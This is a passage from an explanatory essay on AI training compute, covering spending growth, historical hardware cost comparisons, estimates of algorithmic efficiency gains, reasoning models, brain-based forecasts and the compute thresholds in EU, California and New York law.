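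This result depends heavily on the formula. With an older one, in which loss falls more slowly with computation, the peak comes after about ten years. Small differences in loss may also matter a great deal in long tasks. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a 20-step task succeeds 12 per cent of the time, while at 95 per cent it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point and find that large developers keep their advantage for longer on such tasks. They are unsure whether the model applies to systems that generate their own training data. Their evidence on training is inconclusive, and the gap between small and large models looks constant or even growing.

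### How much of the growth was spending

Laboratories pulled ahead mainly by buying more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI divided the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three parts.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53 times | 33% |

An individual with one computer and one month benefits only from faster chips.

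Cost estimates give a similar result. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Chip-hours grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year (1.69 × 1.53), so the cost of an hour on one chip stayed roughly constant while the chips became faster. Spending accounts for about 60 to 75 per cent of the growth in computation, depending on which of these estimates we use.

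Spending was still rising quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both figures include the cost of training models and of running them for customers.

Spending can't grow at this rate indefinitely. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) finds that, under most of its assumptions, training compute is growing faster than would maximise a developer's profit. If spending levelled off, training runs would grow only as fast as hardware improved, and the wait for home training would stop getting longer.

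### Could a landmark have come earlier?

These dates take each landmark's release as given, but we can also ask whether earlier hardware could have produced the same system. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of training Anthropic's Claude Opus on old machines, including ENIAC (an early electronic computer built for the US Army) and Titan (the world's fastest supercomputer in 2012). It assumes that training Opus took about 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

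| Hardware | Cost assumed | Useful speed | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $487,000 plus electricity for 9 years | 500 FLOP per second | $9 × 10²¹ |
| Titan, 2012 | $97 million plus electricity for 7 years | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | $12 billion |
| Rented H100s, 2026 | $1.50 per hour | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | $105 million |

All three totals follow from the stated inputs. One ENIAC could do about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in nine years, so the job would have taken 700 trillion of them and cost 70 million times the world's yearly economic output. With Titan, it would have taken 67 copies running for seven years, which a government or a very large company could perhaps have paid for.

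But when the article compares the totals, it mistakenly says that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold between ENIAC and Titan. The correct figure is 719 billion. Because of this error, it concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment between 1946 and 2012. The correct ratio is about 1.7.

The article's figures for investment are also doubtful. It uses growth of 1.5 times a year before 2012 and 4.3 times a year afterwards, which are the rates Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute. Training compute rises with better hardware as well as with higher spending, so these rates seem to count hardware improvements twice. Dividing out those improvements leaves no growth in spending before 2012 and a several million-fold increase since then. The article's main conclusion, that better hardware drove the earlier growth and spending drove the later growth, therefore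 holds despite both problems.

The choice of machines matters too. About 870,000 of the GTX 580 cards that trained AlexNet could have done the same work as the 67 Titans. They would have cost roughly $660 million in today's money, not counting computers, networks and electricity. For ENIAC, memory is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the machine could store only 20 ten-digit numbers electronically.

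Hobbyists have run tiny transformers on the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. A model with 25,000 one-byte parameters would take up less than half of the computer's 64 kilobytes of memory. Each token would take about 50,000 operations, or about 50 seconds at a thousand operations per second. Training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take 7.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. That arithmetic would take the Commodore more than two years and the reference card about a millisecond.

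A transformer could have run on a Commodore 64 home computer 35 years before researchers invented the design, but it would have been almost useless. Even if its parameters filled the computer's entire memory, it would have had about a two-thousandth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

Both exercises assume that someone in the past already had today's methods and training text. MIT FutureTech argues that the ideas were less of an obstacle than the hardware. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described predicting English text from the preceding words in 1948, and Rosenblatt was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. But the right ideas are easy to pick out now that we know which ones worked. The article also leaves out the work of producing the text. Copying GPT-3's 300 billion tokens from printed pages at 50 tokens a minute would take typists about 50,000 working years.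 That is still far more feasible than building 700 trillion ENIACs, so computation was the greater obstacle for a large language model.

For some other landmarks, the hardware existed before the methods or the data. Hippke's slowed-down Stockfish suggests that a 1994 home computer could have played chess at Deep Blue's level. AlexNet's accuracy might also have been possible earlier. The most efficient network of 2019 needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach it, which a 2006 Core 2 Duo could have done in about 20 days at a third of its peak speed. Sevilla and colleagues note that networks at least as large as AlexNet existed in the early 2000s, and that researchers were training convolutional networks on graphics cards by 2006. But the ImageNet contest didn't begin until 2010, so nobody could have trained on its photographs in 2006.

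Better methods may have depended on better hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the computation used in the experiments behind new methods. Excluding methods that needed almost none, the amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, much faster than computing became cheaper. The larger experiments may not have been necessary, since researchers with more chips may simply use them. But if they were, a researcher in 2006 with a computer fast enough to use the methods of 2019 still couldn't have run the experiments needed to discover them.

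## What a count of operations leaves out

Training GPT-4 took about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many operations as training Samuel's checkers program. That ratio measures growth in computation much better than it measures progress in AI, partly because the two programs used their operations very differently.

### Operations of different kinds

Operation counts are most useful for comparing neural networks with one another, because nearly all of a neural network's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. The counts are less useful for Deep Blue and Watson, because Deep Blue's chess chips did no floating-point arithmetic and Watson's programs mostly searched and compared text.

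Even among neural networks, some valuable improvements don't change the number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a way of relating tokens to one another that saves time and energy by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. It made some training set-ups three times faster, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026.

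Other changes stop training from failing. In a large network, the corrections to the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing, and the network then stops learning. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that most work on model design was valuable mainly because it made more computation usable. A count of operations includes the larger training run but not the design work that made it possible.

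### Reasoning models and the cost of an answer

Training compute also excludes what a system does after training. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was far stronger when it searched than when its network chose moves alone. Language models can now do something similar. Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, many developers have sold "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers typically train them on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the steps that led to a correct result.

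The extra steps use more computation. At 2N operations per token, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it writes 20,000 tokens, it needs 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, 40 times as much. On the reference card, the wait would rise from about five seconds to more than three minutes.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times as much training compute. Part of that gain comes from shifting computation from the developer's training run to the user's answer, so a table of training compute reflects the smaller training run but omits the extra computation used for each answer.

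*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of answers by multiplying the number of tokens a model uses on a test by their price. Comparing only prices per token is a common mistake, because a reasoning model can cost less per token than an older model but more per answer. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models offering the best value, and roughly half as fast among all models. On a test of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

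Some of this came from cheaper chips and some from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better methods, the study included only open-weight models, which any company can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold a year.

Over the same period, the cost of running a whole test stayed flat or rose, because newer models were often larger and generated more text, which cancelled out the savings. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. The evidence for that test is thin. It includes only 21 price points, and the confidence interval for the fall in the price of a fixed score includes zero. Even so, the general pattern is that matching last year's score costs much less this year, while getting the best score costs as much as before or more.

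### How quickly the computation for a given ability falls

Hernandez and Brown found that better methods cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar gains in other fields. Over about 20 years, better methods made programs for linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources, 9 times faster, and programs for a harder variant 50 times faster. Better hardware contributed a factor of 20. Researchers also found that 2019 programs running on 1999 computers solved about as many logic puzzles as early-2000s programs running on 2019 computers.

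For language models, the same study used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on how well they predict text. It fitted this formula:

loss = A ÷ N′^α + B ÷ D′^β

N′ is the number of parameters and D′ the number of training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows steadily with the publication date, so a 2020 model counts as larger than an identical one from 2015. The size of the factor shows how much methods improved. The computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

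At about that rate, the saving between 2014 and 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, which is larger than any comparison in the data shows. The formula also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, an assumption Anson Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the study, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with test scores. Tests go out of date quickly, so few old and new models have taken the same ones. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests by giving each model an ability C and each test a difficulty, so that a model gets half marks when the two are equal. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this method. They then related ability to training compute F:

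C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with computation, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in four sizes with one recipe, and got 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

Small errors in k have large effects because k is in the exponent. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. With all the uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

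The study also found that ability had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, a few months before the first reasoning models appeared. This is suggestive, but the method also detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time when the researchers tested it on artificial data that had none.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated an even higher rate in 2025. For each of several score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average.

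| Estimate | What it compares | Reduction per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined test scores | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | cheapest model at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | text prediction, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 times | not stated |
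| Patel and Han | easy tests, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Scher's best guess is 20 times, and the range given is his own 80 per cent range. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

### Why the estimates disagree

Scher measured how little compute later developers needed to match a score already reached. Matching a score is easier than reaching it first, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the larger model's own training. Test scores also rise when developers tune models for the tests, and reasoning models score higher by using more compute on each answer.

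A trend line through only a few models can also be very steep for reasons unrelated to better methods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, and Epoch AI estimates that it used a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall 240-million-fold in a year. A more likely explanation is that Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently. Scher's estimate for one score level was a 30,000-fold fall per year, so his median is more trustworthy than his average.

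Estimates that agree may measure different things. The forum post compares the threefold rate for training models with the threefold rate that *The Price of Progress* gives for running them, and argues that the second comes mostly from small models learning from large ones. It also suggests that a third figure, a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, may involve double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. Calling the recovery a 1.5-fold gain in methods, while also counting the new chips at 60 per cent utilisation, would include the same gain twice.

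### Gains that appear only at large scale

The low rates in the table come from small models. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a new method depends on the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, a harder target. Most other improvements they tested each reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and these savings showed little sign of growing with scale.

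They then extended the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they take for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between parameters and text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same set of improvements might reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 20.

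These savings at large scale are extrapolations. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the fitted lines extend about 100,000-fold beyond the data. Epoch AI's newsletter, using figures the paper has since revised, gave a total saving of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The finding that scale matters is better supported than either total.

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, some measured progress in methods is really growth in computation. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only enlarged its training runs would gain a larger advantage over an LSTM with each new model. A study would therefore show progress every year if its baseline were the LSTM, but none if its baseline were the 2018 transformer. In one projection by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of transformers improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all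 relative to an ordinary transformer.

This matters for training at home, where runs are small. Patel and Han trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the reference card could do in less than a day and a half. They found that methods and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. That is close to the rate for GPT-2, so of the two assumptions used earlier for GPT-3, the slower one, which put home training at about 2032, looks more realistic.

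### Data and experiments

Better data probably contributed more to those home-sized gains than better models did. Patel and Han took one publicly available training recipe and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two.

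The 2019 text was similar to GPT-2's training data. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger copy of the web and used a trained filter to select pages likely to improve a model. But the result depends on the tests, most of which were easy multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 text, perhaps because such tests seldom require that knowledge. Filtering may also help large models less, since they have more capacity to learn from lower-quality text and need far more text.

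Developers can spend heavily on data without adding any operations to the final run. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A shortage of new data may also limit future progress, because developers can filter the same web pages only so many times. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would slow a rapid acceleration of AI progress but wouldn't stop it.

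A count of operations also leaves out experiments. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale, so laboratories need big trial runs to tell which are worth keeping.

### Sutton and Brooks on computation

The best-known argument that computation is the main driver of AI is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, that this helps at first and then stops helping, and that general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually work better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

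Several of the cases here support him. AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games, and a general language model roughly matched Watson's accuracy without its specialised scoring programs. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the ability of language models rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and more text, and the rest to better methods.

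The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that successful systems still depended on human knowledge, which had moved into the design of the network and the preparation of the data. For example, people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, so the networks didn't have to learn this from examples. Brooks also objected that relying on ever more computation used a lot of energy, and that chips were no longer improving as they once had.

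AlexNet is good evidence for Brooks's first point. It recognized objects better than Google's network did, on far less hardware, and its convolutional design probably helped. KataGo supports both men's views, because it saved computation through general improvements as well as ones specific to Go.

Sutton and Brooks were mainly arguing about how to do research. Both could be right about that, and computation could still be the most useful single number for comparing systems. The number is useful for comparing neural networks of about the same date but much less useful across decades, because better methods and larger budgets arrived together, as they did in chess.

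### Forecasts based on the brain

If computation were nearly all that mattered, we could forecast AI by asking when computers would match the brain. Moravec tried this in a 1997 essay, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave:

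1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

He expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. Whether he was right depends on whether one FLOP counts as one instruction. If it does, the RTX 5090, a $1,999 card from 2025, reached his figure on schedule, with 105 trillion 32-bit FLOP per second. But a good desktop processor from 2021 ran at no more than 0.4 million MIPS, 1/250 of his figure.

Reaching the figure didn't by itself give anyone a machine with human abilities. The card can run impressive language models, but their ability comes from training runs that would take the card centuries or longer. Moravec's comparison covered the speed of a working brain but not the computation needed to train one. Individual tasks can also need far less computation than the brain's size suggests, as Hippke's chess experiment indicates.

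Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy in a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors". She based her estimates on several comparisons with biology. One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years). The highest, for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most of the weight to estimates between these two, for neural networks sized by comparison with the brain. She combined the estimates with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and methods, and got a median date of about 2050 for such an AI.

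GPT-4's training used about 20 times the simple figure for a human lifetime but didn't transform the economy. The evolution figure is still 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4. Because these anchors are so far apart, the forecast depended heavily on its other assumptions, and one of them now looks too cautious. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years, while the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about eight months. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this error may have made her date more than a decade too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, and her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s, according to the newsletter.

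Nobody can score her forecast yet, because its main date is in the future. But the revision came mostly from new evidence about AI, with very little about the brain.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers also use training compute as a stand-in for ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

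California and New York set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than that number of integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the same threshold for federal reporting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

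| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no | no |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | yes | no |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | yes | yes |

The table applies the thresholds to uncertain outside estimates and isn't a legal finding. The American threshold falls between the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

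The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it covers a shrinking share of capable models as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the EU's law entered into force in August 2024 would need about 10²⁴ two years later, or 10²³ if the fall were tenfold a year. Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model reasons before it answers, and a small model taught by a larger one may stay below the threshold unless the rules count the larger model's computation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

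Supporters of thresholds reply that developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, while abilities become clear only after it ends. A threshold also spares most small developers any duties. It works better for choosing which models to examine than for measuring danger, and the EU's law partly treats it that way. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, a developer can argue that a model above that figure doesn't pose one, and the Commission can change the figure as technology improves. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.
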